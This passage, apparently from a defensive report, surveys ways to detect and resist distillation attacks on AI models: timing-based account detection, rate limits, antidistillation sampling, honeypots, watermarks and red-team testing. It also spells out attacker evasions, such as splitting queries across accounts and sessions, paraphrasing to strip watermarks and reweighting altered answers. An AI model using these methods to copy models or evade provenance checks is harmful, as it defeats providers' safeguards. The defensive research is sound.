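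Links between accounts can reveal attackers that the query detector missed. For example, if the detector finds 12 of a campaign's 50 accounts and those 12 share three payment cards, the provider can search for other accounts that use those cards. When the early version of Khilar's group detector raised a correct alarm, 94% to 100% of the accounts it named belonged to the campaign, but it named only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts. Starting from 30% of the campaign's accounts, Khilar recovered 96% to 100% of them by searching only for accounts with similar query topics, although this test assumed that the provider knew the size of the campaign.

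Links between accounts can mislead, because people in one office or university may share an internet address. Attackers can also make these links harder to find. According to Anthropic, Moonshot hid its coordination by using various account types and several routes to Claude. Proxy networks spread their traffic over Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms, so one company may not hold all the payment and network records. For this reason, Anthropic shares technical indicators with cloud providers and other AI laboratories.

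Request times are harder to disguise. Khilar's November study examines accounts that take work from the same pool of programs. Suppose eight programs share 40 accounts, and each waits for an answer before sending its next request. No more than eight accounts are ever busy at once, and when one falls idle another soon starts. The total stays much steadier than it would for 40 independent customers. Khilar measures this with the ratio

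R = Var(N) / Σ Var(Xᵢ)

where Xᵢ is the number of requests that account i has in progress, N is the total for all the accounts, and Var is the variance, which measures how much a number fluctuates. Independent accounts give a ratio of 1. If the eight programs are each busy 80% of the time and choose accounts at random, the ratio is about 0.2.

The provider starts with a few accounts it has already identified, then ranks the others. An account ranks higher if it tends to be busy while the known ones are idle, or if it starts a request just after one of their answers ends. Khilar tested this on a live system with 742 accounts, with 20% of each campaign's accounts already identified. For several ways of dividing work among accounts, a randomly chosen campaign account ranked above a randomly chosen unrelated one 92% to 100% of the time after 20 minutes. For others, the figure was 64% to 81%,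 compared with 50% for guessing. The results were similarly strong for some types of account pool when Khilar inserted them into production logs from Chutes, a service that runs AI models.

One of the easiest pools to find belonged to a simulated legitimate company that spread its work over ten accounts. Timing analysis can show that accounts share software, but not what the software is for. It also fails completely if each program uses only its own account, because the records then look like those of honest customers running batch jobs.

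### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can send in a given time. An extraction campaign can therefore collect no more answers in that time than the limit multiplied by its number of accounts, though the limit does not identify who is behind them. If a provider lowers the limit from 1,000 requests a day to 100, an attacker who wants a million answers in ten days needs 1,000 accounts instead of 100. The additional accounts give the provider more sign-ups and payments to link.

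Limits also make the timing evidence harder to avoid. When limits are loose, a campaign can keep each program on its own account without losing throughput. Khilar found that when limits were tight and the campaign could run few programs at once, doing this held it to 55% to 61% of its possible throughput. Still, no limit that ordinary customers could accept would stop a relay that sends six requests a day from each account.

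A provider can also test a suspected group of accounts by slowing them during randomly chosen periods and checking whether the work moves to other accounts. Because the periods are random, the provider can calculate how often such a pattern would arise by chance without relying on past traffic, which an attacker may have contaminated. In Khilar's October simulations, this test caught every campaign that reassigned its delayed work, but it also flagged an innocent team with backup accounts 82% to 98% of the time. The test is also slow, since twelve one-week periods take almost three months.

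Anthropic combines several of these measures. 许 reports that it sets tighter limits on accounts that keep trying to extract Claude's reasoning, and that since 24 September 2026 it has charged for requests that its safeguards block. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the start of an attack, and says that turning distillers away has cost it meaningful revenue.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that its new methods cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. The figure covers these methods together, including restrictions on access to reasoning traces, so it does not measure detection alone. Any such estimate also depends on recognising the harvesting, since a relay that Anthropic never noticed would be missing from the totals both before and after the change.

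## Altering answers to weaken or mark copies

A provider that fails to detect an extraction campaign still controls the answers the campaign collects. It can include less information in each answer, change its answers so that a surrogate learns less from them, or hide a provenance signal in them that reappears in models trained on them. Each of these measures can also make the answers less useful to honest customers, who use the same service.

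### Sending less information

The simplest measure is to stop returning probabilities. This makes it harder to calculate a language model's last layer, but it barely hindered surrogate training in Krishna and colleagues' experiment. Customers who use probabilities to judge how reliable an answer is would lose them for little gain in protection.

Hiding the reasoning trace removes much more useful training material. Commercial services often return a summary of the trace with the full final answer, so customers can follow the reasoning in outline but can't check every step.

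*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) tested how much protection the summaries give. The researchers trained small surrogates on material derived from the summaries and answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. They then trained the surrogates further with reinforcement learning, in which the surrogate attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. After this, the surrogates in the Claude and GPT tests were about as good at maths as surrogates trained on the full hidden traces.

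Imperfect traces were probably enough because they only had to help the surrogate solve a problem occasionally. In related tests, imitation widened the range of problems that a surrogate could solve at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning made it solve them more reliably.

The surrogates had at most 3 billion weights and the tests covered only mathematics, so the result may not hold for large commercial models or other skills. Summaries also have other benefits, such as keeping passwords in a hidden trace from leaking. Still, the result is a reason for caution about Anthropic's estimate of how much its new defences reduce harvesting, because the estimate measures the amount of data, not what a surrogate can learn from the data that remains.

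A provider could go further and leave steps out of the final answers. But as Javaheri and colleagues point out, a researcher who asks for a proof needs the same steps as an attacker who wants to train on it.

### Antidistillation sampling

Some defences keep the trace visible but make it worse training material. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, change how the victim picks each token. Since the provider doesn't know which surrogate the attacker will train, it uses a small model of its own, called a proxy, as a substitute. The victim gives every possible next token w a score

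s(w) = log p(w)/τ + λΔ(w)

and picks a token with probability proportional to e^s(w). Here p(w) is the victim's normal probability for the token, τ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, and λ sets the strength of the defence. The term Δ(w) estimates how much training on the token would harm the proxy's performance on a chosen task.

Calculating that harm directly would mean retraining the proxy for every token in the vocabulary. Savani and colleagues use a shortcut:

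Δ(w) = [log q′(w) − log q(w)]/ε

The proxy gives the token w a probability of q(w). A copy of the proxy, with its weights moved a small step ε in the direction that makes it worse at the task, gives the token a probability of q′(w). If q′(w) is higher than q(w), training on that token should push a surrogate in the same direction.

Suppose τ is 1 and the victim is choosing between three words.

| Next word | Normal probability | λΔ | Altered probability |
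|---|---|---|---|
| add | 60% | −0.5 | 32% |
| then | 30% | 0.5 | 44% |
| fibre | 10% | 1 | 24% |

The victim now picks the helpful word about half as often, and the irrelevant one more than twice as often.

In the experiments, the victim had 7 billion weights, and the proxy and surrogate were different models with 3 billion each. Savani and colleagues compared antidistillation sampling with simply raising the temperature, which also spoils the answers. Both methods could push the surrogate's maths score below its level before distillation, but the victim's own accuracy fell to 20% with a higher temperature and was still 70% with antidistillation sampling.

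Accuracy doesn't measure all the harm to honest users, because the final answer can be right even when the trace is nonsense. In one published example, from a setting where the victim answered 70.8% of questions correctly, the problem was to work out a painter's monthly sales. The trace repeated the word "fiber" and ended with a refusal to help with sales calculations, but the text after it solved the problem correctly. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports traces that switched to another language in response to an English question. Providers show traces for customers to read, and traces like these are of little use to them.

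DOGe, another method from 2025, alters the model itself. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as retraining only the victim's last layer to make the victim's token probabilities differ as much as possible from a proxy's. The change affects every customer unless the provider also keeps an unaltered version.

Trace rewriting, by Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), changes the content of the reasoning. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes two such approaches. One instructs a language model to produce reasoning that is less useful for distillation, and the other changes tokens after generation to increase a proxy's errors. Allouah and colleagues found that rewriting can significantly lower the quality of the traces.

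### Attackers who adapt

Most tests of these defences assume the attacker trains on every answer equally and then stops. Allouah and colleagues instead model a game in which the provider alters its answers within some limit and the attacker decides how much weight to give each one. The attacker's best response is to weight each answer in proportion to e^(ηv), where v is its estimated usefulness and η controls how selective the attacker is. With η at 1, an answer with a usefulness of 2 counts about seven times as much as one at 0. One altered trace in their data consisted mostly of the word "raiding", and an attacker using this weighting would largely ignore it.

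Weighting the answers raised surrogates' accuracy on maths tests by roughly half against the leading defences, without any new queries. A score of 20%, for example, would become 30%. Allouah and colleagues treat this gain as a minimum because real attackers could do more.

Allouah and colleagues also propose a faster defence, Product-of-Experts, which combines the victim's token probabilities with a proxy's. This suppresses tokens to which the victim assigns a much higher probability than the proxy does, because a surrogate would learn most from them. On school maths problems, generation took about 1.6 times as long as normal with this method, compared with 2.9 times for the leading alternative, and an automated judge rated its traces more highly. Its advantage is mainly speed, and they conclude that distillation remains difficult to stop.

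Javaheri and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling against a surrogate that was then trained further with reinforcement learning. The three strengths they used cut the victim's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three weakened the surrogate at first. After reinforcement learning, the surrogates from the two lower strengths performed almost as well as one trained on unaltered answers, and better than one trained with reinforcement learning alone. The damage lasted only at the highest strength, which also made the victim's answers very bad for all users.

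Serious developers use reinforcement learning anyway, so needing it to copy a model may not add much to their costs, even though it takes a lot of computing power. Javaheri and colleagues also think that even a 10% loss of performance would be too much for a commercial service. Their surrogate had only half a billion weights, so the balance may differ for larger models.

### Sharing random numbers between accounts

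In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this drawback by changing only the random numbers that a model uses to choose its tokens. A computer generates these numbers from a starting value called a seed, and each answer normally gets an unrelated seed. Under lossless anti-distillation sampling (LADS), the seed depends on the question's topic and on how many questions on that topic have already come from the account.

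A customer with one account gets a new seed for each question, so the answers are as varied and as good as before. An attacker might send the same question from 50 accounts to collect 50 different solutions. If it is each account's first question on the topic, all 50 requests use the same seed and return the same solution.

The mathematical argument concerns the generalisation gap, the difference between a surrogate's error on its training data and on new data. With K accounts sending T queries each, the upper bound on this gap normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT). In the simplest version of LADS, it shrinks only as 1/√T because the extra accounts add nothing new. With 50 accounts, the bound is about seven times larger.

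Diao and colleagues tested the full method with a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model as the victim. They asked each question in ten different wordings and gave similar questions the same seed 70% of the time, to allow for mistakes in sorting questions by topic.

| Test | Surrogate | Before training | After ordinary answers | After LADS answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | Llama 3.1 8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
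| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math 7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| MATH (competition maths) | Llama 3.1 8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math 7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | Qwen2.5 7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

The surrogates still made 56% to 81% of their normal gains. The test also favours the defence, since LADS works by removing variety from answers to similar questions. Diao and colleagues expect it to be less effective against a campaign that covers many topics, or an attacker who works out how the provider groups questions.

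The method is lossless only for one account at a time. Two users who ask the same question may get the same answer, which could be awkward for students who submit work to the same teacher. Researchers who query a model from many accounts would also see less variety than the model really produces. Diao and colleagues recommend giving such users separate access to the model without the method applied.

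### Knowledge honeypots

In computer security, a honeypot is a decoy that wastes an attacker's time. *Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) applies the idea to attackers such as QEDKS, which find new questions in the victim's earlier replies. Its honeypot contains 1,500 real but nearly useless topics for each field, such as the ancient theory that disease comes from an imbalance of bodily fluids. When a session looks suspicious, the provider adds a sentence mentioning one of these topics to each reply. If the attacker asks about that topic, the answer mentions more topics from the honeypot.

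With GPT-4.1 as the victim and a budget of 500 queries, the honeypot cut the surrogates' average agreement with the victim from 44.0% to 37.8% across five medical, financial and legal tests. In a medical test with 200 queries, over 90% of the queries sent after detection went to honeypot topics. HoneypotNet, the best of the earlier defences in the comparison, reduced average agreement only to 42.4% and lowered accuracy for ordinary users by about 1.5%.

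The suspicion score rises with the length of a question, the use of words such as "define" and "explain", and the number of queries in the session. A medical student revising for an exam might well get a high score. Dai and Dong measured false alarms by scoring 8,242 benchmark questions and trying several thresholds.

| Threshold | Honest questions flagged | Surrogate's agreement with the victim |
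|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 62.3% |
| 0.4 | 4.2% | 59.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 56.4% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 54.1% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 63.7% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 65.8% |

Only one of these thresholds both worked and raised no false alarms. Among simulated honest heavy users, 95% scored no more than 0.57, which is close to the threshold of 0.6. A wrongly flagged customer would still get a correct answer, with a true but irrelevant remark at the end, so a false alarm does less harm than with most other defences.

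The honeypot did little against attackers who fix their questions in advance, because they never follow its hints. It also tracks suspicion separately for each session, so when the attacker divided the 500 queries among 20 sessions, the honeypot lowered agreement by 1.1 points instead of 8.2.

### How a watermark passes to a surrogate

A provenance signal helps the victim's owner show that another model learned from the victim's answers, but it leaves the surrogate's abilities largely intact. One kind is a watermark, a slight secret bias in the choice of words. In a design that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues published in 2023, the preceding text and a secret key determine which words in the vocabulary are marked. The provider slightly raises the logits of those words before the model chooses the next word.

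Suppose "big" and "large" fit a sentence equally well and each has a probability of 50%. If "large" is marked and the provider adds 1 to its logit, its probability rises to 73%. A reader would not notice, because both words make sense. The watermark rarely changes the choice of word when only one fits, as in a name or the result of a sum, so short factual answers carry very little of it.

A surrogate trained by plain imitation learns to reproduce the victim's word frequencies. If the victim writes "large" 73% of the time in this context, the surrogate's loss is lowest when it does the same. The surrogate can inherit this bias without its owner knowing about the watermark. Because the marked words change with the context, the surrogate learns the bias best for common phrases. Training on other text weakens the bias.

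Sander and colleagues (2024) called this inheritance radioactivity. According to Diao and colleagues' summary of the work, traces of the watermark were still detectable in a model even when only a small fraction of its training data was watermarked.

To test a suspect model, the owner has it write text and uses the key to count the marked words. If half of the vocabulary is marked in any context, an unrelated model should produce about 500 marked words in 1,000. The p-value is the probability that an unrelated model would produce at least as many marked words as the suspect did.

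| Words tested | Marked words | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 510 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 560 | 0.00008 |
| 100 | 56 | 0.14 |

A count of 510 in 1,000 words is unremarkable, but an unrelated model would reach 560 only about once in 12,000 tests. The same 56% share in 100 words is weak evidence, so the owner needs plenty of text. The calculation is also valid only if each word is independent evidence, so the owner should count a phrase once even if the suspect model repeats it 20 times.

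GINSEW (Zhao and colleagues, 2023) hides a secret wave pattern in the probabilities from which the victim chooses its words. The owner then looks for the same wave in the suspect model and gets a signal strength instead of a p-value. Antidistillation fingerprinting (Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the victim's word choice, as antidistillation sampling does, but does so to leave a detectable mark. In Liu and colleagues' matched comparison, surrogates did not consistently inherit any of these signals.

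Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that an attacker can remove a watermark by paraphrasing the answers before training on them. Paraphrasing replaces many of the victim's words, which carry the bias. When Liu and colleagues paraphrased answers that carried the radioactivity watermark, the signal in the surrogate weakened, but the surrogate's fidelity also fell by more than half, from 0.377 to 0.173. Its accuracy fell by only two points, so an attacker who wants a capable model more than a faithful copy may accept the lower fidelity.

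### False claims of ownership

A positive test can also implicate a developer who never used the model. Customers publish the model's answers on websites, and the developer may collect those pages as training data. If enough of the text carries the watermark, the developer's model may inherit it. A model trained on a surrogate's answers could also inherit the watermark. The test can show that watermarked text probably reached the suspect's training data, but the owner needs other evidence, such as account records, to show who collected the text and whether they broke any terms.

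The accuser may also be dishonest. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) warns that someone can manufacture evidence against an independently built model, for instance by choosing test questions that unrelated models tend to answer in the same way. With a watermark, the accuser could try different keys on the suspect model's text until one gave a low p-value. Someone who tried 12,000 random keys would expect about one to give a p-value of 0.00008 or lower, even if the suspect model had never been trained on watermarked text.

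An owner can guard against the accusation of choosing a key to fit the suspect model by giving an independent party a digest of the key before releasing any watermarked answers. Anyone can later check that the owner used that key. The independent party also has to limit how many keys an owner registers, or the owner could register thousands and reveal only the one that best fits the suspect. A further check is to run the same test on several models that certainly had no contact with the victim, because a fair test should find no watermark in them.

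### Altering answers for suspected distillers

The three US agencies' advice to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers is meant to make the collected answers less valuable, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Altering only suspicious accounts' answers leaves most customers unaffected. But the agencies also say in their advisory that the accused companies run quality checks to detect countermeasures. Those checks would catch obvious changes, while very small ones may do little damage. *Hiding in Plain Sight* tries to avoid both problems by changing only a few influential parts of each trace.

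The policy also depends on identifying attackers correctly. Because attackers are rare, even an accurate detector can flag far more innocent customers than attackers. A blocked customer knows that something is wrong and can appeal, but one who gets subtly altered answers will probably keep trusting and paying for them. At the lowest strength that Javaheri and colleagues tested, a model that normally gets 80 answers in 100 right would get 72 right, and the customer could not tell which eight were newly wrong. Altering answers about drug doses or the load on a beam to protect a model would put people at risk.

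Altering answers is much less dangerous if the facts in them stay correct. A provider can shorten the reasoning summary or add a watermark on fairly weak suspicion, because a wrongly suspected customer loses little. Giving wrong answers is hard to justify even on strong suspicion, since a provider confident enough to do so could close the account instead.

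## How to test a service against extraction

A provider can learn how much an attacker would gain from extraction by testing the attack on its own service. Testers with written permission query the service as an attacker would, train surrogate models on the answers and measure what the surrogates learned. They need to protect or delete the surrogates afterwards, because a successful test produces a working copy of the provider's model.

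### Access, budget and queries

Testers begin by writing down what the attacker knows and can do. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found that few were comparable. It sorted the attacks by the attacker's data, the detail in the original model's answers, and whether the copy had the same architecture as the original. None of the 24 possible combinations appeared in more than 11 papers, and a quarter appeared in none.

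This description should also include the attacker's starting model, though 29 of the 47 papers did not report whether the surrogate had any earlier training. In one experiment in Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber's *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025), a surrogate that started from random weights agreed with the victim on 50% of test pictures after 1,000 queries. A different network, already trained on a large public collection of pictures, reached 81%. The first surrogate needed more than 10,000 queries to match that. A test with a weak starting model will therefore make a service look safer than it is.

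*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) distinguishes an attacker's query budget, the total number of requests, from the data budget, the number of different prompts. An attacker with 1,000 prompts and 10,000 queries can send each prompt ten times and choose among the answers. The paper also distinguishes services that only accept a prompt from those that let customers write the opening words of the reply. It uses antidistillation sampling to show that such assumptions about the attacker's budgets and access can change whether a defence is judged effective.

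Every query counts towards the budget, including those the attacker uses to check progress. Testers should record how many queries the attack had used when the surrogate stopped improving, because an attack with a budget of 50,000 may get most of its benefit from the first 5,000.

Next, the testers draw one list of prompts, remove any that appear in the final evaluation, shuffle the rest and save the order. A test with 1,000 queries then uses the first 1,000 prompts of the 10,000-query test, so the two tests differ only in size. Attacks that generate their own follow-up questions can't use a fixed list, but the testers can limit them to the same number of queries. If the testers save the victim's answers, every attack that uses the list can train on the same answers.

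### Controls and the gap closed

A surrogate's final score means little without its score before training. Testers can combine the two with the victim's score:

gap closed = (after − before) / (victim − before)

If a surrogate scores 50 before training and 60 after, and the victim scores 80, the attack closed a third of the gap. If the surrogate had started at 60, training did not improve it, and if it had started at 65, training made it worse.

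Several experiments described earlier provide all three scores.

| Attack and test | Before | After | Victim | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation, 64 queries, PIQA | 62.2 | 76.0 | 82.8 | 67% |
| LoRD, 64 queries, PIQA | 62.2 | 78.5 | 82.8 | 79% |
| QEDKS, 500 queries, MedQA | 49.0 | 62.0 | 75.5 | 49% |
| GAD, 200,000 queries, chat | 50.0 | 52.1 | 51.7 | 124% |

A small error in any score would greatly change the GAD figure, which looks the most impressive, because it is based on a gap of only 1.7 points. Testers should choose tasks on which the victim scores well above the untrained surrogate.

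The surrogate may have closed the gap by learning only the expected form of answer, not the victim's knowledge. It could have learned that form from any competent model. To check this, testers can train the same starting model on a freely available model's answers to the same questions. If this second model closes just as much of the gap, the attacker gained little from querying the victim. Testers should also repeat each training run with different random seeds to see how much the score varies by chance.

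### Measuring capability and fidelity

Oliynyk and colleagues recommend reporting capability, fidelity and the victim's accuracy. A high fidelity score can still mislead, because two good models agree on most questions by being right. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, surrogates with the victim's architecture reproduced 95% to 98% of the victim's correct labels but only 21% to 51% of its mistakes. Agreement on the victim's mistakes is therefore a better sign of copying, and testers should report it separately.

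The test questions must be typical of the service's real use. When the same researchers trained surrogates on 1,000 computer-generated pictures, the surrogates scored at least 93% on other generated pictures but only 66% to 67% on real photographs. An attacker who had only generated pictures would have greatly overestimated the surrogates' accuracy on photographs.

### Detectors and attackers who adapt

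The provider should run its detectors on the same queries that trained the surrogate. If a detector would have led the provider to close the account after 3,000 of 10,000 queries, the testers should train a surrogate on the first 3,000 answers and measure that one. If the testers use different queries for extraction and detection, the detector could catch the queries it is tested on but miss the ones that trained the surrogate.

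To measure a detector's false alarm rate, a tester needs ordinary traffic that was not used to set the threshold. To be 95% confident that the detector flags fewer than 1% of ordinary batches, the tester needs about 300 independent batches with no false alarms.

The testers then repeat the attack with knowledge of the defences. They might divide the queries among more accounts, discard answers that look damaged, paraphrase answers to remove a watermark, or add reinforcement learning after imitation. They have to repeat the whole process for each change, because a trick that defeats a detector or watermark may also ruin the training data. Oliynyk and colleagues note that tests against adaptive attackers are already standard in research on inputs designed to fool classifiers.

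### The decision rule and when to retest

Before sending the first query, the provider should decide what result would make it act. For example, it might accept a defence only if no attack costing less than $10,000 closes more than 20% of the gap on any protected task, averaged over five runs, and the defence lowers accuracy for honest customers by no more than one point. The right limits depend on what the model can do and how much harm a copy could cause. A provider that sets them after testing can pick out a flattering result, since six attacks and six tasks produce 36 scores.

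The result applies to the service as it was on the day of the test. Some later changes require repeating only part of the test.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new model | The whole test, including the controls |
| A new API field or setting | Every attack that could use it, including attempts to calculate weights |
| A changed detector or threshold | Detection on the saved traffic, and training if the alarm now comes at a different point |
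| A better open model for attackers to start from | The untrained score and the strongest attacks |

New API settings deserve particular care because two settings that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. Carlini and colleagues' cheapest attack on OpenAI's models needed both logit bias and log probabilities, so testing either setting alone could have missed it.

### MEA-Bench

MEA-Bench, the October 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, uses much of this procedure to compare six attacks and ten defences. Its prompts come from a fixed pool of 100,000, 80% from real chatbot conversations and the rest from eleven public question sets. Two attacks, Model Leeching and QEDKS, however, build their own questions. The attack comparison used the two Llama models described earlier.

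The benchmark gives no accuracy scores for the untrained surrogate or the victim, so the gap closed cannot be calculated. However, Kurt (2026) measured the same untrained Llama model on three of the six accuracy tests in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, a study of file compression. HellaSwag tests everyday common sense, MMLU general knowledge and GSM8K school maths. In the last column, repetition is the share of four-word sequences in a reply that repeat earlier ones.

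| Surrogate after 1,000 queries | HellaSwag | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of six tests | Fidelity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 72.20% | 58.64% | 84.84% | 61.10% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| Model Leeching | 72.18% | 63.35% | 77.48% | 61.05% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| LoRD | 66.37% | 46.40% | 84.46% | 57.41% | 0.289 | 0.188 |
| SODA | 72.09% | 58.47% | 85.06% | 61.12% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
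| GAD | 70.80% | 35.10% | 86.05% | 55.80% | 0.148 | 0.563 |
| QEDKS | 66.82% | 58.52% | 84.08% | 59.10% | 0.349 | 0.119 |
| Untrained model (Kurt) | 72.51% | 63.50% | 77.63% | – | – | – |

The Model Leeching surrogate scored within 0.4 points of the untrained model on all three tests, so it may have gained no capability. The other five surrogates scored lower than the untrained model on MMLU and higher on GSM8K. The GSM8K comparison is rough because Kurt gave five worked examples before each problem and Liu and colleagues gave none.

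Four of the attacks also ran with 100 and 10,000 queries. The table gives average accuracy, followed by fidelity.

| Attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 60.70%, 0.343 | 61.10%, 0.337 | 60.54%, 0.139 |
| SODA | 60.86%, 0.344 | 61.12%, 0.338 | 61.44%, 0.159 |
| Model Leeching | 61.68%, 0.337 | 61.05%, 0.073 | 56.30%, −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.88%, 0.350 | 59.10%, 0.349 | 57.69%, 0.350 |

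The 100-query results also help estimate the missing baseline. Plain imitation adjusted the weights once every 32 examples, so 100 answers allowed only about three adjustments, and that surrogate was probably still close to the untrained model. If so, 1,000 queries added almost nothing to the surrogate's accuracy or fidelity. The victim and the surrogate come from the same developer and model family, which may explain why their outputs were similar from the start.

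More queries may still help an attacker. At 10,000 queries, the plain-imitation surrogate's repetition rose to 0.464, which suggests that the training had gone wrong. Liu and colleagues trained small add-on sets of weights and did not tune their configuration for each method or number of queries. They also ran QEDKS without the step that picks questions the surrogate finds hard, and gave GAD 1,000 prompts, compared with 200,000 in its original test. Results at 10,000 queries are also weak evidence about campaigns that collect millions of answers.

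### What the defences did in MEA-Bench

To test the defences, Liu and colleagues switched to a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 victim and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 surrogate that had not been trained to follow instructions. They ran three attacks with 1,000 queries each. The table gives average accuracy and fidelity without a defence, then how much each changed under the three defences that try to make the answers less useful for training. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points.

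| Attack | No defence | Change with antidistillation sampling | Change with DOGe | Change with trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 57.6%, −0.019 | −0.8, −0.025 | −1.1, −0.023 | −0.3, −0.005 |
| QEDKS | 63.3%, 0.142 | −3.5, −0.216 | +0.4, +0.038 | −0.8, −0.052 |
| SODA | 57.7%, 0.043 | +0.6, −0.002 | −0.2, 0 | −0.6, −0.006 |

Without any defence, the surrogate trained by plain imitation gave replies no more like the victim's than unrelated text would be, so the defences had very little imitation to prevent. QEDKS was the only attack that had produced some likeness. Antidistillation sampling clearly weakened it, while DOGe made it slightly more effective.

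Most of the other changes are too small to interpret. With the two Llama models and 1,000 queries, plain imitation with no defence scored 61.1% in the attack comparison but 58.3% in the later rewriting test. Whatever caused this unexplained 2.8-point gap could easily also cause a difference of one or two points between defences.

The query detectors examined batches of 50 queries. MMD and SEAT flagged every batch from QEDKS, whose templates make its questions look alike. MMD flagged no batches from plain imitation, which drew its queries from the fixed pool, and SEAT flagged 5%. PRADA flagged at most 5% of batches from either attack. But Liu and colleagues measured false alarms on only four ordinary batches. PRADA flagged one, which gives its reported false-alarm rate of 25%, and the other two detectors flagged none. A detector that wrongly flagged half of all ordinary batches would have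 about a 6% chance of flagging none of the four.

The watermark results show most clearly why controls matter. The radioactivity watermark test gave the QEDKS surrogate a p-value of 0.000000025, which looks like very strong evidence that it had trained on marked answers, but a surrogate trained on unmarked answers got 0.000000026. Repeated phrasing is one possible cause of the second surrogate's low p-value. Without the second test, a provider could have accused an innocent developer.

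DuFFin, the tenth defence, is meant to detect a copy by comparing its answers with the victim's on 508 multiple-choice questions. The untrained Qwen model agreed with the victim on 27.8% of them. Agreement fell to 25.2% after plain imitation and 25.4% after SODA, but rose to 46.7% after QEDKS, which closed 26% of the gap to perfect agreement. Qwen's own instruction-following version, which had not been trained in any of the attacks, agreed on 70.5%, so DuFFin would have ranked it as the most likely copy.

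### Rewriting the answers

Liu and colleagues tested two ways an attacker could remove a watermark before training, again with the Llama models. One paraphrases the answers, and the other translates them into French and back.

| Watermark | Trained on marked answers | After paraphrasing | After translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation fingerprinting | 60.29%, 0.325 | 56.67%, 0.140 | 48.86%, 0.035 |
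| GINSEW | 56.31%, 0.376 | 56.17%, 0.167 | 51.11%, 0.047 |
| Radioactivity | 58.05%, 0.377 | 56.05%, 0.173 | 48.62%, 0.088 |

Translation did much more damage than paraphrasing, lowering accuracy by 5 to 11 points and removing most of the fidelity.

The experiment can't show whether either method removes a watermark, because none was clearly present beforehand. The fingerprinting test found no signal in any surrogate, and the GINSEW signal was weaker after training on marked answers than on clean ones. The radioactivity test gave a p-value of 0.31, and an unmarked model would give one that low or lower about a third of the time. Rewriting raised the p-value to 0.53 or 0.80, but the evidence for a watermark was already weak. A useful test of removal has to start with a surrogate in which the detector reliably finds the watermark.

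### DistillGuard and the cost to customers

Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, tested nine settings of simpler defences against a single attacker, who asked each of 10,000 questions once and trained on the replies unchanged. The victim was Qwen3-14B and the surrogate Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Unlike MEA-Bench, DistillGuard also measures how much each defence harms the victim's own answers, using two ratios:

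effectiveness of distillation = defended surrogate's score / undefended surrogate's score

cost to customers = 1 − (defended victim's score / undefended victim's score)

A good defence would make both figures low. The table shows five of the nine settings. The last column applies Jiang's figures for performance loss to the victim's normal maths score.

| Defence | Surrogate, maths | Surrogate, programming | Victim, maths |
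|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 78.4% |
| Strongest paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 72% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of questions | 66.6% | 93.9% | 60% |
| Working removed from answers | 31.4% | 93.9% | 12.6% |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 68% |
| Answers cut off at 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 75% |

Removing the working was the only measure that made a large difference to the surrogate, but it also made the service nearly useless for maths help. This victim model does its calculations in the text of its answer, so without the working it could not calculate properly. The result does not apply to services that reason in a hidden trace and then return a short answer.

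Jiang concludes that most of these defences fail, but the missing control weakens that conclusion. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the untrained surrogate scores 75.5% on MATH, the source of DistillGuard's 500 maths problems. If that score is comparable, training on the victim's undefended answers made the surrogate worse at maths, so there was no gain for a defence to block. Programming is a better test because the undefended attack probably closed about half the gap between the untrained surrogate and the victim. The report gives the untrained surrogate's score as 84.8% on a slightly easier version of the programming exam, and the victim scored 98.8%.

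Jiang's first ratio can make a successful defence look ineffective even when the attack works. Suppose a surrogate scores 60 untrained, 64 when trained on normal answers and 60 when trained on defended ones. The ratio is 0.94, which suggests the defence did almost nothing, although it blocked the entire gain. The gap-closed measure would fall to zero.

When Jiang replaced 30% of the victim's answers with answers meant to be wrong, the victim's programming score fell by only about 1%, so most of the supposedly broken programs must have worked. The surrogate's strong programming score therefore doesn't show that it can learn from bad code. Testers should check that a defence really changed the answers before they judge its effect on the surrogate.

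Testing with a simple attacker can show that a defence fails, because a more skilful attacker could use the same method. But a defence that stops a simple attacker may not stop a more skilful one, who could, for example, check DistillGuard's answers with a calculator or by running the code, then train only on the correct ones.

### Tools and guidance

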